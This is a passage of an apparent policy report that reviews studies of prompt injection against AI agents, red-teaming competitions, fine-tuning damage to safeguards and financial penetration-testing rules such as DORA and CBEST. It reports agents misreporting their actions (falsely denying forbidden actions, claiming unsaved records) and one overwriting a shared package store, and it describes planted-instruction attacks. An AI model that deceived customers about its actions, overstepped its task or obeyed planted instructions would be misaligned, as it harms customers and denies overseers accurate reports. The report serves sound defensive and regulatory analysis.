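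A harness can also look safe because its agent does very little. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 157 series of office tasks, most of which begin harmlessly and later ask for a dangerous change, such as removing a required approval. GPT-5.3 Codex made the dangerous change in 23.1% of cases in the researchers' own harness, but in only 3.8% in the Codex harness. It also rarely made the harmless edits in the Codex harness, and its score for being both safe and useful fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. A tester who reported only the rate of dangerous changes might therefore recommend an agent that does little useful work.

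The other three models in that comparison changed little, and each series ran only once in each harness, so differences of a few points could be chance. The rates below are comparable within a row but not between studies, because each study counts success differently:

| Study | Model | Lowest attack success rate | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarnessRisk* | GLM-5.2 | 12.6% (Nanobot) | 54.7% (OpenClaw) |
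| *HarnessRisk* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.3% (Nanobot) | 65.4% (Hermes) |
| Feng and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) |
| Feng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 64.1% (Pi) | 70.4% (Codex) |
| Bisconti and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Codex | 3.8% (Codex) | 23.1% (researchers' own) |
| Bisconti and colleagues | GLM 5.1 | 20.6% (researchers' own) | 23.4% (OpenClaw) |
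| Bisconti and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91.0% (Hermes and OpenClaw) | 92.9% (researchers' own) |

The harness also made little difference in *SABER* (2026), a benchmark of 716 tasks for coding agents, which found nearly identical rates of harm in three harnesses. Huyut (2026) cites this result in *The Harness Is the Model*, whose own experiment is closer to the insurer's business. It simulates a retail bank whose agent checks customers' identities, refunds fees and cancels loans, and it uses code to compare the agent's actions with the bank's rules.

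Four open-weight models, all small enough for a bank to run itself, each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. The harnesses gave the model the same role and tools but differed in features such as whether it saw the full rule book or had to search it. One model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. It ranked first of the four models in one of these harnesses and last in the other. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no detectable difference between harnesses. The evidence that the harness affects some models more than others is suggestive but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

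Some faults appeared in every harness, including frequent errors in applying rules that depend on counting days, such as a 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan. A model developer could find such a weakness once for every deployer, and a harness vendor could fix it by having ordinary code count the days.

The simulated customers were sometimes impatient but never hostile, so the experiment measures how well the agent follows rules, not how well it resists attack. In 26% of the cases where the agent broke a rule, it falsely told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action, so a tester who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

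### Harnesses built to reduce risk

A developer's results can also make a finished agent look more dangerous than it is. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to design a protective harness for each of 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of work: file management, finance and telecoms customer service. On average, the success rate fell from 50.9% to 12.6% for harmful requests from users, and from 40.4% to 7.4% for instructions hidden in other content. The agents completed 79.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.1% without the added protection.

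Three existing defences, each used unchanged for every model and kind of work, did worse overall than the tailored harnesses. Two let more than 31% of the hidden instructions succeed. The third was about as safe as the tailored harnesses, but its agents completed only 56.4% of ordinary tasks. Each combination faced 35 attacks of each kind, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one model.

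The harnesses tailored to finance tracked a series of transactions, because selling an asset and paying an outside account may each be allowed but can together drain an account. Those for telecoms checked whether the caller was entitled to the information they requested. A vendor could write the finance check for all its insurance customers, but each insurer would have to tell the vendor which payments are normal. Some protection carried over without tailoring. In a separate experiment, harnesses that Li and colleagues designed on one set of tasks blocked every attack on another set that used unfamiliar tools.

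*Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. et al., 2026) tests a simpler safety layer, which gives the model extra instructions, marks outside content as untrusted and filters some replies. The largest comparison covered six models, with 225 attacks on each. The share of unsafe answers fell from 12.9% to 7.1% for MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% for Gemma 4 31B, the two models with the highest initial rates. The other four showed no statistically significant change.

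Even the two significant results are fragile. Khan and colleagues made 18 comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, two or more would still reach the 5% threshold by chance about 23% of the time. But the shortage of significant results is weak evidence that the harness had no effect. A model that gives unsafe answers to 4% of 225 attacks fails only nine times, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. The harness also gave the models no working tools, so the study did not test tool use, the feature that makes an agent most dangerous.

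The same study suggests that deployers who write their own safety instructions can make a model more likely to complete harmful tasks. When the filter found nothing suspicious in a request, the harness told the model so and encouraged it to finish the task, even if the request was a disguised harmful one that the filter had missed. Claude Haiku 5.5 completed none of the harmful tool tasks without the harness and 16% with it, while MAI Code 1.1 Flash went from 12% to 28%. Each model was given 25 tasks, so each increase amounts to four tasks. A later wording removed the increase for both models but also led models to refuse more legitimate work.

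### From the sandbox to a working agent

These experiments all use simulated or isolated environments, which can exaggerate the danger. Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with their permission checks switched off, and Huyut's simulated bank carried out every action the agent requested, including forbidden ones. The insurer's harness would block an unapproved payment of €5,000 even if the model requested it. The results therefore apply better to weakly protected agents than to carefully configured ones.

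A sandbox can also make an agent look safer than it is. Most of the attacks were written in advance, whereas a thief can study the insurer's replies and try again. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. Feng and colleagues warn that this could skew results in either direction, since an agent may become cautious if it suspects a safety test and take more risks if it suspects a test of skill.

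AI judges add another source of error. In an earlier round of their work, Khan and colleagues reported that hidden instructions succeeded in 18% of cases against GPT-5.3 Codex without their harness, but they then found that the judge had often treated mentioning an instruction in a summary as obeying it. With a corrected judge and new cases, none of the instructions succeeded. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge harmful chemistry answers, including its own, and did not have chemists check them. Feng and colleagues used code to check for harm, so the gap of almost 49 points they found for GLM-5.3 does not have this weakness.

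The comparisons are also limited for the insurer's purposes because their main commercial harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, are chiefly tools for programmers, and none of the products tested was made for handling insurance claims. None of the studies connects its attack success rates to real incidents, so a fourfold difference in those rates does not imply that one harness would lead to four times as many thefts. An insurer that receives few attacks might lose little money with either harness.

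### Fine-tuning and safeguards

As well as changing the harness, the insurer has trained its model further on past claims, and such training can damage a model's safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) largely removed those of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. That second finding matters more for honest deployers, who would have no reason to expect it.

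Betley and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Emergent Misalignment*, that the damage can spread well beyond the subject of the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some questions unrelated to code. The training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. An insurer's archive could also contain bad examples, such as payments that staff approved without the required checks, but whether these would do similar damage is an open question.

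Hahm and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, studied a case closer to the insurer's. They trained models on harmless examples of agent tasks, including web browsing and coding. The models became better at these tasks but also more likely to carry out harmful ones. An insurer that measured only how accurately its agent settled claims could therefore see an improvement and miss the loss of safety.

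The harness comparisons above used models as their developers had released them, so they do not show how a fine-tuned model would behave in a new harness. The safety losses from fine-tuning and from the new harness might add together, or a strict permission check might prevent the fine-tuned model from doing harm. The insurer can find out by attacking the finished agent, then repeating the attacks with the original model in the same harness. If only the fine-tuned version fails, the insurer has reason to change the training data or go back to the original model. If both fail, it should look first at the agent's permissions.

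## What adversarial testing of agents finds and misses

Adversarial testing is good at finding faults, since skilled testers who attack an AI agent for long enough usually find a way to misuse it. For the same reason, it is poor at proving that no faults remain. Its value to an insurer that deploys an agent depends on how closely the attacks resemble those the agent will face, and on what the insurer does with the results.

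### Two public competitions

The largest body of public evidence comes from two competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that sells automated red-teaming. Leading model developers and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored both. Participants competed for prizes by trying to make agents misbehave in simulated jobs, in fields such as finance and healthcare. They did not know which model they were attacking. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first competition, held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) covers the second.

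| | 2025 competition | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |

The similar shares mean little, because the competitions allowed different attacks and counted success differently. In the 2025 competition, participants could talk to the agent directly or plant text in something it would read. The later competition allowed only planted text, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid the attack from the user.

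The 2025 results support the worry about agents that open mail from strangers. On average, attacks using planted text succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. Participants eventually broke every model in every scenario.

In the later competition, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

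The lowest success rates slightly understate the risk to an insurer. The most robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, but they often revealed the attack in their reply, so many of those attempts were not counted as successful. An insurer still loses the money if its agent pays a thief and then reports the payment, though its staff might find out sooner.

Other features of the competition exaggerate the danger. Participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew which action to trigger. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any separate filters. A fraudster writing to the insurer would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. However, a thief with more time, or more to gain than a share of $40,000 in prizes, might find an attack the participants missed.

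### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in both competitions. Gray Swan turned 4,700 of the successful attacks from 2025 into a benchmark, and most models tested at the time failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's results, reports that by April 2026 single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview, and that the rate stayed near zero after 100 attempts.

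TechFeed reports that Anthropic and its partners then replaced the benchmark because it had become too easy for Claude models. On the new benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases when given one attempt and 2.0% when given 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

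Other tests from autumn 2026 are less reassuring. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, found that attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by an AI model, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tests attacks on models that write compliance documents, the average success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 was 10.7%. Four categories of attack succeeded 5% of the time or less, so at least one other category must have succeeded much more often.

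The result of an adversarial test can depend as much on the testing method as on the model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two tests of Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection. In the first, Reflection used a single fixed attack message, which succeeded in 3.1% of runs on one benchmark and 3.6% on another. For the second, it hired Gray Swan to run an automated attacker that adapted its approach and could try up to 200 times per scenario. Few individual attempts worked, but in most scenarios at least one did. The two tests used different scenarios and harnesses, which may explain part of the gap, but an insurer that bought only the first kind of test would still get a much more reassuring report.

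*CART* (2026) more directly compares letting each test influence the next with replaying a fixed set. The first method uncovered more failures in every model where the comparison was possible, and the difference was largest for agents. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the 2025 competition, Zou argues that fixed benchmarks give a false sense of security. Zou works at Gray Swan, which sells an alternative to such benchmarks, but the Beam and *CART* results are consistent with this argument.

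Testers also find more when they know the deployer's rules. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated airline's customer service agent, which ran on GPT-4o. An automated attacker that had studied the airline's policy got the agent to break it in 70% of runs. Two generic methods succeeded in 50% and 35% of runs, and simulated customers who simply asked for what they wanted succeeded in 42.5%. The experiment used only 20 airline tasks, each run four times, and the model is now old. But the comparison supports testing by deployers, since an insurer can give testers its claims rules and a model developer cannot.

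Agents built on leading models can misreport what they have done, as the agent in Huyut's simulated bank did. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, reports that such agents sometimes claimed to have saved a record without using the tool that saves it, or skipped a mandatory compliance check without mentioning it. Bousetouane works for the company whose testing tool the study used, but anyone with the agent's logs can verify such failures. Testers of the claims agent would therefore need the record of every tool call as well as its letters to customers.

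### What success rates and clean results mean

The earlier calculation for hostile emails also applies to these results. The lowest success rate in the later competition was 0.5% per attack. At that rate, if attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

Repeated attacks succeed less often in practice than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, which succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates are lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so many of the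 extra attempts go into hard ones. The insurer runs one particular agent and cannot tell from an average whether that agent is easy or hard to break.

An attacker who succeeds can also reuse the attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked a second time. A thief who finds one fake invoice that the claims agent wrongly approves could therefore expect to profit from it more than once before someone notices.

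The opposite case is a test in which every attack fails. If testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%.

When every attack in a test fails, dividing three by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the attack success rate. After 300 failed attempts the bound is 1%, and an agent at that bound would still have a 95% chance of falling for at least one of the next 300 similar attacks. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts. For the 129 browser scenarios in which nobody broke Opus 5, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of such scenarios in which it would be broken.

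Very small tests can reveal a fault, but they are weak evidence that there isn't one. Gray Swan also checked whether Beam would cause harm to finish a task. In one set of five runs, Beam never sent passwords to a deceptive address, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 45%. In another set of five, Beam could finish the task only by overwriting a package store that other people relied on, and it did so three times. Those runs establish a problem, but five are too few to show how common it is.

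The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the agent will face. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to a single test, and failed attacks, however many, don't show how often an untried method could succeed. Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a personal assistant that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks by members of the public. The formula would put the upper bound at 0.05%, but Willison says the result "provides no guarantees" against a more sophisticated attacker. He advises against deploying an agent where prompt injection could do irreversible damage. On that advice, the insurer should keep phoning customers before it changes their bank details, however good the test results are.

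### Whether findings become fixes

Testing makes an agent safer only if someone fixes the weaknesses it finds. The best evidence that a fix worked is a second test, and most of the published examples come from companies that develop models. Reflection added a short instruction to its harness telling the agent to treat tool output as data and ignore any commands in it, then repeated its fixed attack on Beam and ten other models. *ARES* (2026) describes a system that finds a model's weaknesses, repairs them and searches again. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI used attacks from an automated tester to train a newer model. VentureBeat gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 with and without Anthropic's extra safeguards.

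The rates below are comparable within a row but not between rows:

| Change | Rate before | Rate after | Attacks in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection's instruction, with the Inkling 1T model | 43.4% of runs | 1.1% of runs | The same fixed attack |
| Reflection's instruction, with GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% of runs | 5.2% of runs | The same fixed attack |
| Repair by *ARES* | 63.5% of searches found a fault | 4.3% | A second round of red-teaming |
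| OpenAI's training, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 | Over 95% of attempts | Under 10% of attempts | One known technique |
| Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4.8, in a coding setting | 7.03% of single attempts | 2.09% of single attempts | An adaptive attacker |

These are large improvements. Any deployer could write an instruction like Reflection's, which lowered no model's score on ordinary tasks by more than about five percentage points. But the retest used the attack that Reflection already knew about, and Reflection warns in its report that the result does not cover attackers who adapt. Dziemian and colleagues point out that adaptive attackers have easily beaten defences with previously reported attack success rates of 0%.

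Blocking attacks one at a time is an especially weak defence. In the later competition, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A filter that recognised one of them might miss the rest, but fixing the weakness they share could protect many different agents. Attacks that beat strong models are particularly useful for checking such a fix. In the benchmark built from the competition, the 44 attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so a retest that reused only those would be a poor check on a well-defended agent.

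Fixing every failure may not be desirable either. The remaining failures in *ARES* often involved ambiguous requests, and trying to eliminate them tends to make a model refuse legitimate work. A law that required deployers to eliminate every successful attack could lead the insurer to deploy an agent that turns away honest customers.

These retests don't cover repairs that limit what the agent can do, such as the mandatory phone call. Such repairs leave the model just as easy to fool, so the retest should measure whether money reaches the wrong account. A tester who counted only the model's requests would report that the repair had achieved nothing.

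None of these retests involved an ordinary deployer's working agent. They are good evidence that repairs can work, but they cannot show how often firms fix the faults reported to them.

### How long a result stays valid

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may pass a test at launch but fail it after a model upgrade. It recommends turning every successful attack into an automated test that each new version must pass before release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests doing the same with selected attacks and using the records as evidence in a product's safety case.

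For the insurer, this would mean keeping the forged notice as a permanent test and running it overnight after every update. That would catch an old fault if it returned, for instance after more fine-tuning. The insurer would still need testers to re-examine the agent whenever it gave the agent a new power, because the saved test would not catch a new fault created by a new tool.

The test result also becomes outdated even if the insurer changes nothing, because attackers learn. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's centre for AI standards, calls security evaluations "a continuously moving target". Gray Swan held its competition on planted instructions six times between late 2025 and August 2026. That frequency suits comparisons of new models, but it would be excessive for a small broker whose agent rarely changes. A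 rule could set a maximum gap between tests for unchanged agents, though there is little evidence on how long that gap should be.

Two tests of an unchanged agent can also give different results. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, caution that an attack success rate applies to a particular session and may not be reproducible, and they suggest averaging over repeated runs. If 5 of 100 attempts succeed in February and 3 of 100 in June, the difference could easily be chance, so a regulator should not treat it as proof that the agent was repaired.

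### Criticisms of red-teaming as assurance

Red-teaming began as a way for armies to challenge their own plans. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI companies have made it too narrow by reducing it to finding flaws in finished models. They want red teams to include lawyers and specialists in the field as well as engineers, and to examine the whole system and the organisation around it, from the first decision to use AI until the system's retirement.

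The criticism applies in part to the competitions above, which put models into simulated jobs with the organisers' tools and permissions. But the criticism is a reason to test deployed systems, as supporters of a duty on deployers want. CAISI makes the more modest argument that competitions show how well models resist determined attackers and help users choose between them. An insurer could use the rankings to pick a model and then commission a test of its own agent.

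The broader version of red-teaming would be hard to require by law. A regulator can check whether testers made an agent pay the wrong person, but can't easily check whether managers seriously questioned their need for an agent. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that practices from conventional cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that the tools for the whole-system testing they propose still need to be developed. Requiring it would therefore be premature, even if it is good advice for managers.

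Their other main complaint is that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless a firm records, ranks and reduces the problems found, then checks the repairs. They do not measure how often firms fail to do this. A law could require a retest of serious faults. Majumdar and colleagues don't think a firm must address every risk its testers identify, so the insurer could still accept a minor one if it recorded its reasons.

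They also stress that testing before launch cannot anticipate every problem, and recommend continuous monitoring afterwards. For the claims agent, an alert when several customers' bank details change to the same account could expose the theft even if every tester had missed it.

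## How penetration-testing mandates work in finance and government

The UK's financial regulators have asked large firms to commission attacks on their own systems since 2014, and the EU has required some firms to do so since 2025. These rules were not designed for AI agents, but they specify who must test, what the testers attack, who hires them and who sees the results, so they show what a testing requirement for organisations that deploy AI agents might involve.

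### Ordinary and advanced tests under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation on the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its chapter *Digital operational resilience testing* sets two levels of duty. The ordinary level requires every firm except the very smallest to run "appropriate tests" at least once a year on all systems and applications that support its critical or important functions, roughly those whose failure would seriously damage its finances or services. The testers may be employees or outsiders, provided they are independent, and the firm must fix the problems they find. The FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, adds that firms should test after larger changes, incidents and upgrades.

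DORA's ordinary testing duty leaves the choice of test largely to the firm. The regulation's examples of tests range from questionnaires and vulnerability scans to source code reviews and penetration tests, so a firm could comply for a particular system without having testers try to break into it.

At the advanced level, firms that the authorities select must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval for a particular firm. DORA does not apply to brokers that are small or medium-sized businesses, so the small broker in the earlier examples would have neither duty.

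### How authorities choose the firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and lists firms that must undergo threat-led testing unless the authority decides that a particular firm's importance or risk does not justify it. The list includes systemically important banks, the clearing houses and securities depositories that markets depend on, the largest trading venues, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years.

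An insurer is usually listed for mandatory penetration testing only if it exceeds two sets of thresholds. The first set is more than €1.5 billion in yearly premiums and more than €10 billion in technical provisions, the money set aside for future claims. There is also a condition on the insurer's share of the national insurance market's assets, but it is written for companies that sell life insurance, and it is unclear how it applies to one that sells only home and motor policies. The insurer must then exceed at least one higher threshold, such as €3 billion in premiums or €30 billion in provisions. A company with €2 billion in premiums and €12 billion in provisions would therefore usually be left off the list, even if it insured millions of homes.

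Authorities can also add firms after assessing their size, their connections to other firms and the state of their technology. They look at how complex a firm's systems are, how heavily it relies on outside suppliers, and whether it can detect an attack in real time. None of the criteria mentions AI, but DORA requires authorities to consider the "technology features involved", which could include an agent that pays claims without approval.

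According to DORA's preamble, reproduced in *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), only a "small percentage" of financial firms are expected to pay for these tests. The selection is narrow because DORA's purpose is to protect the financial system. If a medium-sized insurer's agent redirected a few hundred claims, the thefts could be serious for its customers but would not endanger that system.

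### One test from notification to attestation

Suppose the authority chooses the insurer with the claims agent and sends it a letter to begin the test. The authority appoints a test manager and at least one alternate to follow the test throughout, and the insurer forms a small control team to run it. Almost nobody else at the insurer may know about the test, because the staff who defend its systems, called the blue team, must believe that any attack they notice is real. For the same reason, everyone involved refers to the test by a code name where possible.

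Within six months of the letter, the insurer must submit a document, approved by its management body, that sets out the scope of the test. The document lists every critical or important function and gives a reason for leaving any of them out. For each function it includes, it names the systems involved and sets "flags", the objectives the testers will try to reach. One flag for claims handling might be to send a payment to an account the testers control. The test cannot proceed until the authority approves the scope.

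The insurer also hires threat intelligence providers to study who might attack it and how, and testers to carry out the attacks. An outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, at least two other members with two years each, and references from five earlier assignments. It must also have insurance against its own negligence. The insurer may not hire a provider that the authority thinks falls short of the rules, unless no fully qualified provider is available.

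Gathering the intelligence typically takes about four weeks. The provider looks for what a criminal could learn about the insurer, such as staff passwords for sale, websites that imitate its own, and careless posts by employees. It then proposes attack scenarios in a report, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Together, the proposed scenarios must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information.

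The insurer may base one of the selected scenarios on a possible future threat instead of a known attacker. It could then test the forged notice in the plumber's invoice even if the provider had found no gang using the technique, but it is not obliged to.

The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and takes place on the insurer's live systems. Testers might begin by emailing staff, take over one employee's account, and work their way towards the claims database. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they do not spend the whole test on one obstacle. Testers report on progress at least weekly. They may not make uncontrolled changes to data, so to attack the claims agent they would probably need invented customers whose bank details they could safely alter.

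When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the blue team then writes its own report on what it noticed and missed. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides must replay it together. They also hold a joint exercise, known as purple teaming, where they can try attacks the testers did not have time for. For the claims agent, the replay might show that the harness logged every change of bank details but nobody was watching the log.

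Once the authority has accepted both reports, the insurer has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The rules do not require a second attack to confirm that the repairs work, but DORA's general provisions require firms to check for themselves that they have fully addressed every weakness.

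Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test. The attestation gives the dates, the functions in scope and whether the insurer used its own testers, but it doesn't have to include any findings. An insurer can therefore receive the same attestation whether its testers reached every flag or none, and a customer who took it as proof of security would be misled.

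The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers the large banks the ECB supervises, explains how a bank can fail to get even an attestation. If the defenders learn of the test in advance, or the bank departs from the rules and does not correct the problem, the ECB may withhold the attestation and require the bank to repeat the test. Being hacked in the test is not a ground for refusal, which avoids the problem discussed earlier that a pass mark would encourage firms to choose easy attacks.

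A test would take about 60 weeks if it used the full six months for scoping and ten weeks for the replay, along with four weeks for intelligence, the minimum 12 weeks for the attack and eight weeks for the plan. That excludes waits for the authority's approval at several stages. The insurer might fine-tune its model or update its harness a dozen times in that period, so parts of the final report could describe a version of the agent that is no longer in use. Threat-led tests are better suited to finding lasting weaknesses, such as a payment system that accepts any instruction from the agent, than to measuring how easily one version of a model can be fooled.

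### Who may carry out the test

A firm can use its own staff for a threat-led test if the authority approves and is satisfied that they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. The team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group for the previous 12 months. At least every third test must use outside testers, and a team that mixes staff and outside testers counts as internal. The threat intelligence provider must always be external.

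The large banks that the ECB supervises may use only outside testers. But the bank chooses and pays them, so it is unclear how independent the testers are. DORA's main safeguard is that the authority takes part in every stage and can reject the scope, the provider or the plan of attack.

### Pooled tests of shared suppliers

The earlier argument for testing model developers or harness vendors was that thousands of firms rely on the same few suppliers. DORA partly addresses this through pooled testing. A technology supplier hires an outside tester, several of its financial customers take part under the direction of one of them, and the result counts as a threat-led test for each customer.

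DORA allows a pooled test only where a separate one is likely to harm the supplier's service to customers outside the financial sector, or the confidentiality of their data. Firms cannot pool tests simply to save money. A company that serves AI models to millions of other businesses could probably meet DORA's condition. However, the supplier has to agree, and the ECB expects to use pooled tests only in exceptional cases.

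Firms that pool a test of a shared supplier must still have their own systems tested. At least one scenario must include the supplier's systems, and others must target the participating firms' functions. Each firm normally follows every step of the procedure and assesses its own risks. If ten insurers rented the same claims agent, testers could check once for a flaw that leaked one insurer's data to another, but they would have to check separately whether each insurer let the agent change bank details and make payments without review.

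Each firm remains fully responsible for complying with DORA, even when a supplier takes part in a test. A similar rule for AI agents would require the vendor to cooperate but keep the deployer responsible, which seems a better fit than placing the whole duty on either one.

DORA separately allows joint tests, in which companies that belong to the same group or rely on the same internal technology provider undergo a single test. Authorities are supposed to prefer joint tests where they reduce costs without weakening the test. An insurance group that ran one claims agent for subsidiaries in six countries could have a joint test without having to show that separate tests would disrupt anyone.

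### The British model

The threat-led tests that DORA requires follow TIBER-EU, a framework that the ECB published in 2018 and updated in January 2025. TIBER-EU is not binding, but it gives detailed instructions for these tests, and several EU countries have their own versions.

The UK's scheme, CBEST, is older and works in much the same way. According to the Bank of England's 2024 guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators ask a firm to undergo an assessment as part of regular supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also volunteer. The guide sets no fixed interval between tests, and a typical assessment takes nine to 12 months.

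Regulators have more control over the scope of testing under CBEST than under DORA. Under CBEST, they identify the business services to be tested, and the firm then proposes the systems behind them. A UK regulator worried about an insurer's AI agents could therefore start by naming claims payments as a service to test. An EU authority would wait for the insurer's proposal and could then refuse to approve it.

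CBEST also has rules against rigged tests. The Bank of England accredits the providers, and standard contract terms let regulators demand draft reports as well as final ones. Providers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a firm has left out vulnerable systems, warned its defenders, altered a report or pressed for a favourable result. Firms must also report providers that manipulate the process. These duties address the kind of behaviour that lawyers described to Schwarcz and colleagues.

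Afterwards, the regulators track the firm's repairs, often for another six to 12 months, and share anonymised lessons with firms that did not take part.

CBEST requires test planners to always consider attacks by a malicious employee or through a supplier, which would be especially useful for testing agents. A hijacked agent resembles a malicious employee because it is already inside the firm's systems and has a legitimate login. Testers could start with the agent's credentials and find out how much damage they could do, without first fooling the model. The results would show the consequences of a successful prompt injection, which the insurer can limit, and would remain useful after a model update.

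### Broader and lighter rules

American financial rules apply to many more firms but require much less of them. *Vulnerability management*, a section of New York's cybersecurity regulation (23 NYCRR 500), requires covered financial companies to conduct a penetration test at least once a year. The testers must attack from both inside and outside the company's systems, but they may be its own qualified staff. The test has no minimum length, and no regulator oversees it.

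The Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, formally titled *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2002), covers financial businesses under the agency's jurisdiction, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. The current text in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, requires a penetration test every year and a search for known vulnerabilities every six months. Firms with effective continuous monitoring are exempt from both requirements, as are firms that hold information on fewer than 5,000 consumers.

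The monitoring exception makes some sense for conventional software, where a scanner can spot a missing update the day after it comes out. It would work less well for the claims agent. Monitoring might detect a changed permission, but the insurer would not learn from it whether a new kind of hostile invoice could exploit a permission that had been there all along.

The payment card industry imposes its testing rule by contract. Version 4.0.1 of its security standard, PCI DSS, requires internal and external penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change. Merchants that outsource all their card processing have far fewer requirements. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires an outside assessor under its Revision 5 rules. Under the UK's CHECK scheme, the NCSC approves companies to test government systems, but the scheme does not itself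 oblige any department to commission a test.

| Rule | Who must test | How often | By whom | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, threat-led | Selected large or important financial firms | At least every three years | Outside testers, or approved staff for up to two tests in three; large banks use outsiders only | The firm; authorities get a summary and repair plan |
| DORA, ordinary | Most financial firms | At least yearly for systems behind critical functions | Independent staff or outsiders | Mainly the firm |
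| CBEST | Firms that UK regulators select | No fixed interval | Accredited outside companies | The firm and its regulators |
| 23 NYCRR 500 | Financial companies that New York regulates, with exemptions | At least yearly | Qualified staff or outsiders | The firm; the regulator on request |
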